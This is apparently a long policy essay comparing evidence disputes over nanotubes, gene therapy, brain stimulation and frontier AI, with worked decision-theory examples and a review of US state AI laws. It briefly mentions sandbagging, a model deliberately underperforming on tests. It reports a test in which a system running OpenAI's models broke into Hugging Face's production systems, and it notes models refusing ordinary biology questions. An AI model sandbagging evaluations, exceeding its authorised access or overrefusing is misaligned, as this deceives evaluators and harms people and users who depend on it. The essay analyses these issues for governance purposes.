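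### Doubtful results and badly designed tests

In some of these disputes, critics pointed to avoidable faults in the tests, such as missing controls in nanotube and gene therapy studies or unsolvable puzzles in Apple's test of reasoning models. When experts dispute a test, officials should therefore have someone inspect it before weighing its results.

Careful tests attract doubt too. METR randomised its first coding trial and Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, but critics could still question what the results meant for other people and later models. In tDCS research, the sham is in dispute. The National Academy of Medicine's governance case study, *Neurotechnology and Noninvasive Neuromodulation*, reports that some researchers found biological effects from sham treatments they had thought inert. If a sham has such effects, they could make the real treatment's benefit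 look smaller than it is or make the sham easier to detect. A better-run trial with the same sham would have the same problem.

When critics can name a fault in a study and a cheap way to reveal it, as the nanotube critics could, the study was probably poorly designed. When the only remedy is a larger, slower trial, the question is probably hard to answer.

Critics' motives are a poor guide to whether their criticism is correct. The manufacturers who challenged the EU's cancer classification of titanium dioxide had money at stake, but they were right about the density calculation.

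### Overselling and trust

Of the four cases, gene therapy best supports the idea that exaggeration discredits later, sounder claims, because some critics declared the field dead when the promised cures did not arrive.

Jesse Gelsinger's death damaged trust for a different reason. The researchers had withheld bad news, which the public may find harder to forgive than optimism. The magazine Distillations reports that they had not told him about side effects in earlier patients or about two monkeys that died after high doses of adenovirus. In January 2000 the FDA suspended human research at the institute. Its director, Wilson, denied that his stake in a gene therapy company had influenced the trial.

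In 2014 the Institute of Medicine reported that public opinion of gene therapy had largely turned from negative to positive, and it credited the promise of treatments for devastating diseases. Hope for treatments therefore helped restore public support, although excessive hope had earlier helped to damage it.

The evidence is thinner for AI. Years of large claims may have made people slower to believe Anthropic about Mythos Preview, but nobody has measured this. Companies can also lose trust by understating, as METR complained that Anthropic did in its August report on the speed of its research.

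### Rules based on claims and rules based on exposure

In the United States, a company can avoid FDA review of a brain stimulator by marketing it for "focus" instead of depression. Exposure rules don't have this gap, since a limit like NIOSH's for nanotubes applies to the air in a factory whatever the manufacturer says about the product.

Developers' capability thresholds resemble the American device rule, because they depend on the maker's own assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's. A model was "High" for AI research if its impact, compared with 2024, was the same as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It could be "Critical" if, for several months, it let the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. Only OpenAI knows how productive its researchers were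 in 2024, so nobody else can check either judgement.

OpenAI's biology threshold compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline is sensible, because a company that compares each model only with the last one could approve many small increases without ever reaching a threshold. But the internet-only group in the 2025 laboratory trial used the internet of 2025, so even that trial did not test the threshold as written.

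Rules that apply regardless of the maker's claims also have gaps. NIOSH cannot enforce its limit, and the EU's strict class for non-medical stimulators does not cover people who build their own. Limiting exposure protects people but produces no evidence about whether a product works, whereas the American rule at least required Flow to run a trial.

The nearest equivalent for AI is limiting who can use a model. Anthropic reduced the danger by withholding Mythos Preview, without anyone first having to agree on how capable the model was. But no rule required the company to withhold it.

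### AI models change faster than materials

A sample of nanotubes from 2006 will have much the same properties if someone tests it properly in 2016, so regulators had time to improve their methods slowly. The OECD set up a working party on nanomaterials in 2006 and supervised tests of 11 materials. The earliest of the new or updated test guidelines listed in *25 years of research and regulation* (2025), a review partly written by OECD and European Commission staff, dates from 2017. In July 2025 the OECD was still validating a cell-based test for genetic damage on nanomaterials. According to the review, one chemical can come in many nanoforms and manufacturers keep developing more complex ones, but each form stays the same while toxicologists study it.

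AI models do not allow that much time. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, their time horizon on software tasks grows about tenfold in a year (2 to the power 12/3.6). Nobody has shown that the help they give with biology grows at the same rate, but the models tested in the laboratory trial of biological uplift were old when its results came out.

If a model could write working exploits in April, its successors almost certainly can too, so a positive result stays useful. But a negative result may be out of date after the next release, as happened to the reports that models could not get through AISI's industrial range.

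### What a null result counts against

A drug company has to show that its drug works, so a good trial that finds it no better than a placebo counts against the drug. When testers fail to bring out a dangerous ability in an AI model, the result helps the developer, although the testers may have failed only because their prompts or tools were poor. A drug company therefore has a reason to test its product well, while a developer that wants to release a model may benefit from a weak test. Developers also like to advertise strong models, which gives them some reason to test thoroughly.

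The cases differ mainly in whether the disputed effect is a promised benefit or a feared harm. Nanotube toxicity and dangerous AI abilities are both feared harms. If a cell test wrongly shows that nanotubes are not toxic, the manufacturer benefits.

In medicine, as in AI, a failed test can reflect a poor attempt. In many early gene therapy trials the gene hardly reached the target cells, much as a tester with bad prompts never sees a model's full ability. A medicines agency can still reject a treatment after such a trial, because it is judging the product and dose that the company proposes to sell. The company can apply again with a better version. An AI tester has no fixed dose to judge, since an attacker can use prompts and tools that the tester never tried.

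### Who can repeat the measurement

Any toxicologist could buy nanotubes, which is why a laboratory in Karlsruhe could expose the fault in a standard test. Outsiders can't independently examine an unreleased AI model, a classified benchmark or the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

The difference in openness between AI and medicine is easy to exaggerate. Anyone can test a released model, and researchers can download and modify open ones. Medicine has not always been open either. For example, some reactions to adenovirus in gene therapy trials went unreported. The main obstacle in AI is access to the strongest models and to companies' internal records, which several of the disputes now concern.

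Physical materials are also easier to control than software. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, describes American attempts to restrict exports of strong encryption software. Motivated users got it anyway, and American companies probably lost sales. The rules also encouraged deliberately weakened versions, and researchers were still finding vulnerabilities linked to them in 2023. An AI model's weights are also a file, so inspectors cannot collect the copies if they leak, whereas they can count the drums of nanotubes in a factory.

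### Harm to users and harm to everyone else

A treatment that doesn't work mainly harms the people who receive it. The National Academy of Medicine gives lobotomy as an extreme example. Surgeons in the United States had performed at least 20,000 lobotomies by 1950, far more than the evidence justified, and many patients suffered serious harm for a small chance of benefit.

When the direct risks are low, regulators may accept weak evidence of benefit. Singapore's regulator rated the evidence for tDCS as moderate and approved it for depression and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. Australia approved some devices, but its psychiatrists' professional body advised doctors to use them in research trials or to review the outcomes of all their patients. The disagreement is partly about how much proof a fairly safe treatment needs, and another trial would not settle that question.

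Dual-use AI abilities such as hacking can harm people who never used the technology. Patients or their parents can consent to the risks of gene therapy, but the owner of a hacked computer has no such choice. According to *Imagining Governance for Emerging Technologies*, in Issues in Science and Technology, health regulation generally aims to prevent harm to individuals rather than to society. Officials who assessed an AI model with hacking abilities by a medicines agency's method would therefore weigh the benefits and risks to its users well, but could miss most of the danger.

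The comparison with medicine fails most clearly for dual-use abilities. Better evidence usually makes it easier to decide about a drug, but it can leave officials no closer to a decision about a dual-use ability.

### What scholars have drawn from genetic engineering

Policy documents disagree about whether AI can be compared with earlier technologies. *Good governance as a response to discontents?* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 49 documents on AI policy from 2016 to 2018. Some said that AI's problems resembled those of earlier technologies, while a European Parliament document described AI as too different for even the internet to serve as a starting point. The paper argues that AI governance has much to learn from other technologies, above all about involving civil society and giving the state a wider role. It also found that the documents often cited uncertainty about AI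 as a reason to be careful with regulation, but hardly ever as a reason to be careful with voluntary codes of ethics. Uncertainty that makes it hard to write a good law probably makes it hard to write a good code too.

Vermeer makes the most detailed comparison between AI and genetic engineering. In both fields private researchers lead development and often raise the alarm themselves, and both attract a lot of money and international interest. But he finds that genetic engineers work with cells and patients that authorities can supervise, and that they broadly agreed on the risks, while AI researchers did not when he wrote in 2024. He also treats AI as dual-use and genetic engineering as not, but only because he sets biological weapons aside. That exclusion limits the comparison, because AI help with biological weapons is one of the main worries about both technologies.

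Vermeer's main example is the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biologists had paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and about 140 people met in California to agree on how to resume them safely. Researchers around the world observed the pause. In 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Vermeer notes that even many of the people who signed the letter ignored the call. He concludes that a pause is unlikely to work without agreement on the risks. This fits the disputes over AI, where people disagree about both the right response and what the models can do.

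Critics question whether Asilomar was a success. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that it let experts confine the debate to technical safety and left the public to react to decisions already made. When the organisers met again in 2000 with a wider group, participants agreed that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because scientists now had large commercial interests. The same objection applies more strongly to AI companies that write and judge their own thresholds. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, accepts that self-regulation can win public acquiescence for a while but believes it has bred distrust in the long run. By contrast, *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) presents the same history as evidence that targeted rules let an industry flourish.

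Both readings can be true, because one concerns who decided and the other how the industry grew. Neither is much help with disputed evidence. Opening the meeting to the public would not have shown whether a dye had stuck to a nanotube, but it might have changed which effects researchers chose to test.

### Lessons from gene therapy oversight and nanotechnology

Scholars drew lessons from gene therapy long before the current debate over AI. In *Who's Afraid of the RAC?*, Kahn (2009) asked whether the kind of oversight gene transfer received was too little, too much or about right for other controversial biomedical technologies. In *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, Finch and Gostin (2026) respond to a critic of NIH's 2019 decision to streamline its review. They want oversight that adapts as a technology develops and effective public engagement, although NIH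 has discontinued the advisory body it created for that purpose. For AI, the part of the old system most useful to copy would be a single body that collects reports from many projects, provided that researchers do report.

The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, by two scholars of innovation, praises nanotechnology governance and recommends it as a model for AI. The article credits early discussions among scientists, companies, campaigners and the public with helping nanotechnology thrive, and criticises governments for consulting mainly company chiefs and technical experts about AI. One of the scholars helped lead the American work on nanotechnology risks, so he is partly judging his own efforts. The article also omits failures such as the voluntary reporting schemes and the unchecked cell tests.

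Others explain the lack of a public backlash differently. *The past and future of RRI*, a paper on responsible research and innovation, notes that promoters feared a repeat of the resistance to biotechnology and set out to do better from the start. *Frames and comparators* agrees that officials took concerns about nanotechnology more seriously than they had in the early days of biotechnology, but adds that critics failed to mobilise much of the public and that the press wrote more about benefits than risks. Good engagement may have prevented a backlash, or most people may never have cared enough to start one, and the history of one technology can't show which explanation is right.

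### Objections to arguing by analogy

*AI is (not) the new* (2026) objects to broad comparisons between technologies because they can lead governments to apply an old remedy to a technology that works differently. It recommends naming the specific property that two technologies share. The comparison of nanotubes with AI models meets this standard, because a negative test result for either may be due to the test method. A compute threshold and the EU's size-based definition of nanomaterials share only their reliance on a convenient proxy, so a better way to measure particles would not help govern AI.

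*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and argues that AI systems are actors in society, so policies that treat them as tools will fail. This argument matters most for agents that choose their own steps. It matters less for disputes over measurement, because testers need to know what a model can do whether or not it counts as an actor. Sandbagging is an exception, because a model may deliberately underperform on a test, which a nanotube cannot do.

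*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives the best defence of comparing unlike technologies. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and finds that many uses of the comparison do not depend on close similarity, such as borrowing concepts, warning against approaches that failed and making ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding that an old policy would not work for AI is also useful. For example, countries that follow the OECD's test guidelines accept one another's safety data, so companies do not have to repeat tests. Governments could want the same for AI, but a guideline that took eleven years to agree would describe models no longer in use.

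Vermeer, who also defends the use of history, repeats a warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". The cases here give some indication of which lessons apply to AI. Lessons about how to run a test, such as using controls and reporting which version was tested, carry over well because they don't depend on the technology. Lessons about timing and who bears the harm carry over badly, since AI models change within months and can hurt people who never chose to use them.

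## How a regulator can act before the effect is settled

Until better tests have been run, officials can weigh the damage each possible mistake would do by how likely it is. Suppose they are considering restricting a new technology that may cause serious harm. The restriction would cost $2 billion whether or not the harm is real. If the harm is real, it would cost $50 billion without the restriction and $25 billion with it.

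### Why a small probability can justify acting

Suppose a disputed effect would cause 50 units of harm if it is real, and a restriction costing 2 units would halve that harm. If p is the probability that the effect is real, the expected cost is 50p without the restriction and 2 + 25p with it. The restriction therefore has the lower expected cost when p is above 2/25, or 8 percent.

If officials think the probability that the effect is real is 30 percent, acting costs 9.5 on average and not acting costs 15. They should therefore restrict the technology even though they think the effect is probably absent. The restriction wastes 2 in seven cases out of ten and saves 23 in the other three.

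### How much a study is worth

Officials often say they need more research before acting. If they could learn the answer at once, they would restrict only when the effect is real, at a cost of 27, and do nothing otherwise. Their expected cost would be 0.3 × 27 = 8.1. Acting without the answer has an expected cost of 9.5, so no study is worth more than 1.4, however good it is.

Delay reduces the value further. Suppose the harm and the cost of the restriction both build up evenly over five years, and a study takes one year and gives a conclusive answer.

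| Policy when p is 30 percent | Expected cost, without the price of the study |
|---|---|
| Never restrict | 15.00 |
| Restrict for five years and never study | 9.50 |
| Study for a year without a restriction, then decide | 9.48 |
| Restrict during the year of study, then decide | 8.38 |
| Know the answer at the start | 8.10 |

Waiting a year for the result before restricting saves almost nothing, because the harm during that year cancels nearly all the benefit of knowing. Restricting while the study runs saves 1.12. This works only if officials lift the restriction when the study finds nothing, and if the restriction does not stop the research that would show it to be unnecessary.

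Studies can also miss real effects. Suppose a test gives an immediate answer and never raises a false alarm, but fails to detect a real effect one time in five. A negative result then lowers the probability of an effect from 30 percent to about 7.9 percent, barely below the 8 percent at which officials should lift the restriction. The test is worth only 0.02. If it misses real effects more often than that, a negative result should not change the decision, and the test is worth nothing. The same may be true of a reassuring evaluation of an AI model when the official doesn't know how hard the testers tried to find problems.

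### Minimax regret and what fails when the numbers are guesses

When experts disagree so much that no value of the probability p is credible, officials can use minimax regret, which doesn't require one. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the choice that would have been best in hindsight. Officials choose the option whose worst possible regret is smallest.

| Choice | Regret if the effect is real | Regret if it is absent | Worst regret |
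|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not restrict | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The rule favours the restriction, as the comparison of expected costs did. But it still needs estimates of the restriction's cost and the harm it would prevent, and in a real dispute those may be guesses too. Acting is worthwhile only if the probability of harm exceeds the cost divided by the harm prevented, so an error in either estimate changes that threshold.

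| Assumption | Probability above which acting pays |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 8% |
| The restriction costs 10 instead of 2 | 40% |
| The restriction prevents a tenth of the harm instead of half | 40% |
| The harm is 5 instead of 50 | 80% |

At a probability of 30 percent, each of these changes reverses the decision. With a harm of 5, the minimax regret choice also reverses, because the worst regret of restricting is still 2 while that of not restricting falls to 0.5. A much larger guess has the opposite effect, since a claimed harm of 5,000 would justify acting even at a probability below one in a thousand. Minimax regret ignores probability altogether. In both cases, whoever imagines the worst outcome decides the result, as Nordmann feared.

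If a hacking tool is as strong as people fear, restricting it also deprives defenders of something valuable, so the calculation for a dual-use ability must include that loss. If the loss is 15, the restriction saves only 10 when the ability is real, and it is worthwhile only if the ability's probability of being real exceeds 20 percent, instead of 8. If the loss is 23 or more, the restriction is never worthwhile, even when officials are certain that the ability is real. More tests of the ability would not help them much, because the decision depends on how much defenders gain from it.

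The calculation is most useful for finding which number the decision depends on. Officials who agree that p is well above 8 percent do not need to agree on its exact value. If the decision depends on how much harm the restriction prevents, they should study that.

### Letting the error rate vary with the severity of the disease

Medicines agencies face a similar choice with every drug trial. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck, whether the illness is mild or fatal. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limit that would minimise expected harm to patients for 25 of the most lethal diseases. They found a limit of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual one, and a stricter limit of 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is less deadly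 on average.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the work, explains the method, which compares the harm of approving a useless drug that has side effects with the harm of rejecting one that works. The harm of a wrong rejection depends on how severe the disease is with existing treatment. Montazerhodjat and Lo measured severity by adding a year's deaths to the years that people lived with disability, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They set the harm from a useless drug's side effects at 0.07 for every disease. A wrong rejection therefore harms a patient with pancreatic cancer about ten times as much as a wrong approval, but harms a patient with prostate cancer less than a wrong approval does.

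The method also counts harm during the trial, including the delay for patients waiting for a drug that works. The recommended trials are therefore smaller for the worst diseases, with about 1,000 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer compared with 2,400 for prostate cancer. Under this method, the conventional limit of 2.5 percent is best only for diseases that are both rarer and milder than most in the study.

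FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market organisation, used the 2015 results to argue that the FDA is far too cautious. It attributes this to the fact that the victims of a bad drug are identifiable and appear in newspapers, while people who die for lack of a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard". This could plausibly make an agency cautious, but by the same calculation the usual limit was too loose for diabetes and breast cancer.

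The results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that half of all drugs entering these trials work. Under that assumption, about 22 percent of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed would be useless. If only one drug in ten worked, the figure would be about 72 percent at the same error rate. The method would then set a stricter rate, because its formula includes the share of working drugs, but the agency would first have to estimate that share. The second assumption is that a single figure for side effects fits every drug, which is crude because a cancer drug may do much more damage than a cholesterol pill.

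A flexible standard can also become an excuse if an agency chooses it after seeing the data. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) discusses the FDA's recent draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new data with earlier evidence. In return for this flexibility, the FDA expects companies to evaluate the design thoroughly beforehand and make the analysis reproducible. An agency that wanted to vary its error rates by disease could likewise publish each rate before the trial starts.

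### Partial approval that widens as evidence arrives

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, proposed an alternative to approving or rejecting a drug outright. In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, Manski (2007) suggested giving a new treatment to a fraction of patients and changing the fraction as evidence arrives. Under a yes-or-no decision, a drug can go to everyone or to nobody, and research on a rejected drug usually stops. Later reports may reveal a wrong approval, but a wrong rejection is often permanent because nobody collects the data that would reveal it.

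He used minimax regret to set the fraction. Let α be the average benefit of the existing treatment, which doctors know, and suppose that the average benefit of the new one lies somewhere between L and U. If a fraction d of patients gets the new treatment, the worst regret from using it too much is (α − L)d, and the worst regret from using it too little is (U − α)(1 − d). Raising d increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That gives

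d = (U − α) / (U − L)

In his example, patients with a deadly disease live an average of 3.5 of the next five years on the existing treatment. Nobody knows anything about the new one, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 5 years. The formula gives the new treatment to 30 percent of patients, which limits the worst possible regret to 1.05 years of life per patient, compared with 3.5 if everyone gets it and 1.5 if nobody does.

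Each year, doctors learn how many of the first patients have survived, and the range narrows.

| Years of evidence | Possible average survival on the new treatment, in years | Share of new patients who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% |

The share drops slightly after the first year because 10 percent of the patients on the new treatment have died, which rules out the best outcomes. By the fifth year it is clear that the treatment is better.

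Few countries could assign treatments to the whole population in this way, so Manski suggested a milder version for the FDA. Final trials would last long enough to measure survival or health instead of a surrogate endpoint. The company could sell a limited quantity under a temporary licence during a trial, and the FDA would review the limit as results came in. In a shorter published version, Manski (2009) argued that longer studies could prevent some problems like those of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. *Adaptive licensing*, a 2012 article, similarly proposed replacing the single licensing decision with repeated rounds of data collection and review.

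Manski's proposal is for the period when the agency does not know whether a drug helps or harms people. The health policy blog Healthcare Economist objected that it is hard to justify limiting a drug that helps people, or allowing any sales of one that may harm them, but this assumes that the agency already knows which kind of drug it has. The blog's practical objections are stronger. Insurers might refuse to pay until full approval, and longer trials would make drug development more expensive. Manski leaves open how the scheme would affect the number of new drugs that companies invent.

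By his reasoning, the restriction in the earlier example would cover 92 percent of the activity instead of all of it, which lowers the worst regret from 2 to 1.84. That assumes the harm grows in proportion to use, as it does with a drug, where treating a tenth of the patients exposes only that tenth to the side effects. With a hacking tool, a single malicious user could attack thousands of companies. Giving an AI model to a few approved organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, therefore protects people mainly because the company chooses who gets it, and much less because the number is small.

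### Elevidys and the limits of conditional approval

Medicines agencies already act early through conditional approval, which the FDA calls accelerated approval. A company may sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

Elevidys, a gene therapy from the American company Sarepta, shows how this can go wrong. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease in which boys lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. They gradually lose the ability to walk, and even with good care half of them die by about 41. The dystrophin gene is too big to fit in the virus used to deliver it, so Sarepta used a shortened version that makes micro-dystrophin, a protein about a third of the normal size. The surrogate endpoint was the amount of micro-dystrophin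 in muscle 12 weeks after treatment.

Sarepta's first randomised trial had 41 boys aged four to seven. Doctors scored their movement on the North Star scale, which covers tasks such as standing up and hopping. Overall, the treated boys did no better than those on placebo. Among the four- and five-year-olds, though, treated boys gained 4.3 points and boys on placebo gained 1.9. The FDA's reviewers recommended against approval, but its outside advisers voted 8 to 6 in favour.

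Peter Marks, who headed the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled the reviewers in June 2023 and approved the treatment for boys of four and five who could walk. In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, he accepted that the trial plan did not include a separate test of this age group, and that the data linking the protein to better movement came from only eight treated boys. He argued that a somewhat greater risk of a false positive was acceptable because the disease is severe and irreversible and has few treatments. This is the same reasoning as in the work on variable error rates.

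He also identified a drawback that those calculations leave out. Patients who receive this kind of virus develop antibodies to it, which may prevent them from having a better gene therapy later. He thought this drawback was too serious for older boys, given how little evidence there was that the treatment helped them. For the younger boys, he relied on a larger trial already under way to confirm the benefit.

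That trial, with 125 boys, failed its main test. After a year, the treated boys had gained 0.65 points more than the placebo group (95 percent confidence interval −0.45 to 1.74). Sarepta had designed the trial to detect a difference of 2.2 points, which is above that range, so the result was good evidence that the average benefit on this scale was smaller than the company had hoped.

The treated boys did better on some other measures, getting up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster than the placebo group and covering ten metres 0.42 seconds faster. Lola Fashoyin-Aje, who led the office that reviewed the trial, wrote in FDA's *Office Director Memorandum* that such differences were likely to be due to chance, because the trial had no safeguard against false positives on these extra measures. This seems too strong for the time to rise from the floor. The p-value for that difference was 0.0025,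 or 0.025 when multiplied by ten to allow for ten comparisons. A small benefit is plausible, but the trial did not show how much it matters to a child.

The results for the surrogate, micro-dystrophin, were worse. Researchers had measured it in only a quarter of the boys. Fashoyin-Aje found that the data on the protein and the main movement scores seemed to point in the wrong direction, but were too limited to confirm or refute a link. Marks compared the protein with two timed tests and found a moderate correlation. The evidence for the measure behind the first approval was still weak, since it came from a few biopsies that the two interpreted differently.

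Fashoyin-Aje recommended rejecting Sarepta's application and asking the company whether it would run another trial in the boys most likely to benefit. In June 2024 Marks overruled the staff again. In his second *Center Director Decisional Memo*, he called the additional measures compelling and noted that the FDA had used two of them as the main evidence for other Duchenne drugs. He gave full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk. For those who could not, he gave accelerated approval, based on the protein and on uncontrolled data from a handful of patients. Fashoyin-Aje warned that such a broad approval would make her proposed trial "highly infeasible", since few parents would accept a placebo when they could get the treatment.

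Conditional approval is supposed to let an agency correct a mistake easily. Here the confirming trial failed, and the agency extended the approval. Public Citizen, a consumer group, criticised both approvals and asked the FDA to change how it settles disagreements between its staff and its leaders. One simple change would be to assign someone other than the official who granted the original approval to judge the confirming trial. The FDA could also state before the trial which result would end the approval, just as it asks companies to state which result would count as success.

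FDA eventually narrowed the approval in response to safety reports. In June 2025 it began investigating two deaths from liver failure in patients who could no longer walk (FDA, 2025). Myshko (2025) reports in *Sarepta adds boxed warning to Elevidys about risk of liver disease* that shipments stopped for a time. On 14 November FDA added its most prominent type of warning to the label and limited the treatment to patients aged four and over who can walk.

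The agency also ordered a study that will follow 200 patients for 12 months to monitor liver injury, according to HCPLive (2025). If the true risk of fatal liver failure is one in 200, the study would still have about a 37 percent chance of recording no such deaths. The study will not show whether the treatment helps, because it has no placebo group and measures only harm. Elevidys was still on sale in July 2026, but sales were falling and competitors were emerging when Sarepta appointed a new chief executive, according to *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026).

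The Elevidys trial also illustrates the looser error rates. If the treatment did nothing, a main result at least this favourable would occur about 12 percent of the time. That is within the limit of about 24 percent that Isakov and colleagues calculated for pancreatic cancer. Their limits assume much larger trials, so they would not apply directly, but a looser standard would mean approving some treatments on evidence like this. The policy is defensible if an agency counts all the harms of a useless treatment, including liver failure and the loss of a later therapy, and withdraws the treatment when better evidence goes against it.

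### Precaution and the demand for evidence in AI policy

The argument over AI is about the same trade-off. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. The worked example is consistent with this, since acting is the better choice at 8 percent. But the principle sets no threshold for how likely or serious the harm must be, so officials could use it to justify nearly any restriction. Critics add that restrictions also do harm. In AI, the counterpart to the invisible graveyard includes medical discoveries that nobody makes because a model refuses ordinary biology questions.

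Many opponents of early AI laws have asked for "evidence-based" policy instead. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that a very high standard of proof makes governments neglect risks that are new or hard to study. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They think the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 ways to do it.

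In the worked example, someone who wants proof before acting requires a probability of perhaps 95 percent when 8 percent would be enough. Casper and his colleagues are right that this choice has consequences and that calling it "evidence-based" does not make it neutral. Their historical examples are less persuasive, because tobacco and fossil fuels both turned out to be harmful, whereas the companies that challenged the evidence on titanium dioxide had found a real mistake.

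In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues make the related proposal that evidence should guide policy and policy should produce more evidence. Governments could encourage companies to test models before release, require them to publish more about safety, watch for harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for faults. This largely agrees with the argument of Casper and his colleagues, who want many of the same measures. The remaining disagreement is over what to do if the evidence takes years to arrive, and a rule that only collects information would not prevent any harm in the meantime.

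Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to restriction itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that governments should prefer resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They say that restricting powerful models to a few companies would be hard to enforce and would make everyone depend on companies whose failure could affect them all. They also distrust numerical estimates of AI risk as a basis for policy, and recommend measures that help whichever view of AI is right, such as stronger defences against hacking.

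Some of these measures would be worth having at any value of p in the worked example. This is true of better software defences if they halve the harm from 50 to 25 and would pay for themselves just by stopping ordinary criminals. They also weaken the case for a restriction. If the restriction prevents half of the remaining harm, it is worthwhile only when p is above 16 percent, twice the original threshold.

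But resilience takes time to build. Withholding Mythos Preview gave software makers time to repair flaws, and defences against a new virus would take longer to build. Good defences may also fail when nobody monitors them, as they did in AISI's December test. A temporary restriction and better defences can therefore work together. Goemans and colleagues treat resilience as a complement to rules for models, since developers cannot test for every improvement that people make after release.

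### State laws that do not require agreement on the risk

Several US states have passed laws that work whether or not officials agree about what AI can do, because they mostly regulate how companies manage and report risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns.

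New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

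In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the Californian law. Policymakers who respond too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and gives government bodies the means to check it. Several of the people involved have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the Californian agency that receives the incident reports, and an adviser now works at OpenAI.

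Mandatory disclosure rules can be worthwhile even if they prevent little harm directly, because they cost little and the information can improve many later decisions. They also avoid the main fault of the voluntary reporting schemes for nanomaterials, since a large developer cannot decline to take part. It is less clear whether the companies will disclose the evidence that matters.

When a company changes a threshold as its models approach it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel biological weapons, the Californian law requires it to publish the new framework and explain the change within 30 days. Critics can then object, but the company may still make the change. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban would probably not have applied to Anthropic's August statement about the speed of its research, which METR criticised but which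 was defensible as worded.

Companies may also remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, though they must explain the removals and keep the full text. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in METR's assessment of the company, which suggests how much this exception could cover.

Incident reports have a similar weakness. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes a hacking test in the summer of 2026 in which a system running OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not have started until OpenAI made that connection.

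California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It mostly covers events that kill or injure people or cause a catastrophe, along with cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody might not count, although officials need that kind of early warning. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and that it must build up its capacity to evaluate models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

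### Outside access and audits

Disclosure rules leave the measuring to the companies. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety effort at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023, thinks this is the main problem. He writes that the government needed evaluators working inside and alongside the leading companies, and that his team had neither the money nor the access to do this. He now runs an AI company, so he has an interest in how the field develops, but he is also criticising his own work.

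Taylor compares current AI evaluation to a chip factory that tests each wafer only when it is finished. Engineers there can tell that a wafer has failed, but not which step went wrong or how to prevent it. He wants evaluators to take measurements while a company develops a model. He also wants the government to publish some of its tests alongside the classified hacking benchmark created by the executive order of June 2026. To those who object that published tests help attackers, he replies that the encryption methods protecting government data are public, and that experts trust them because anyone can look for faults.

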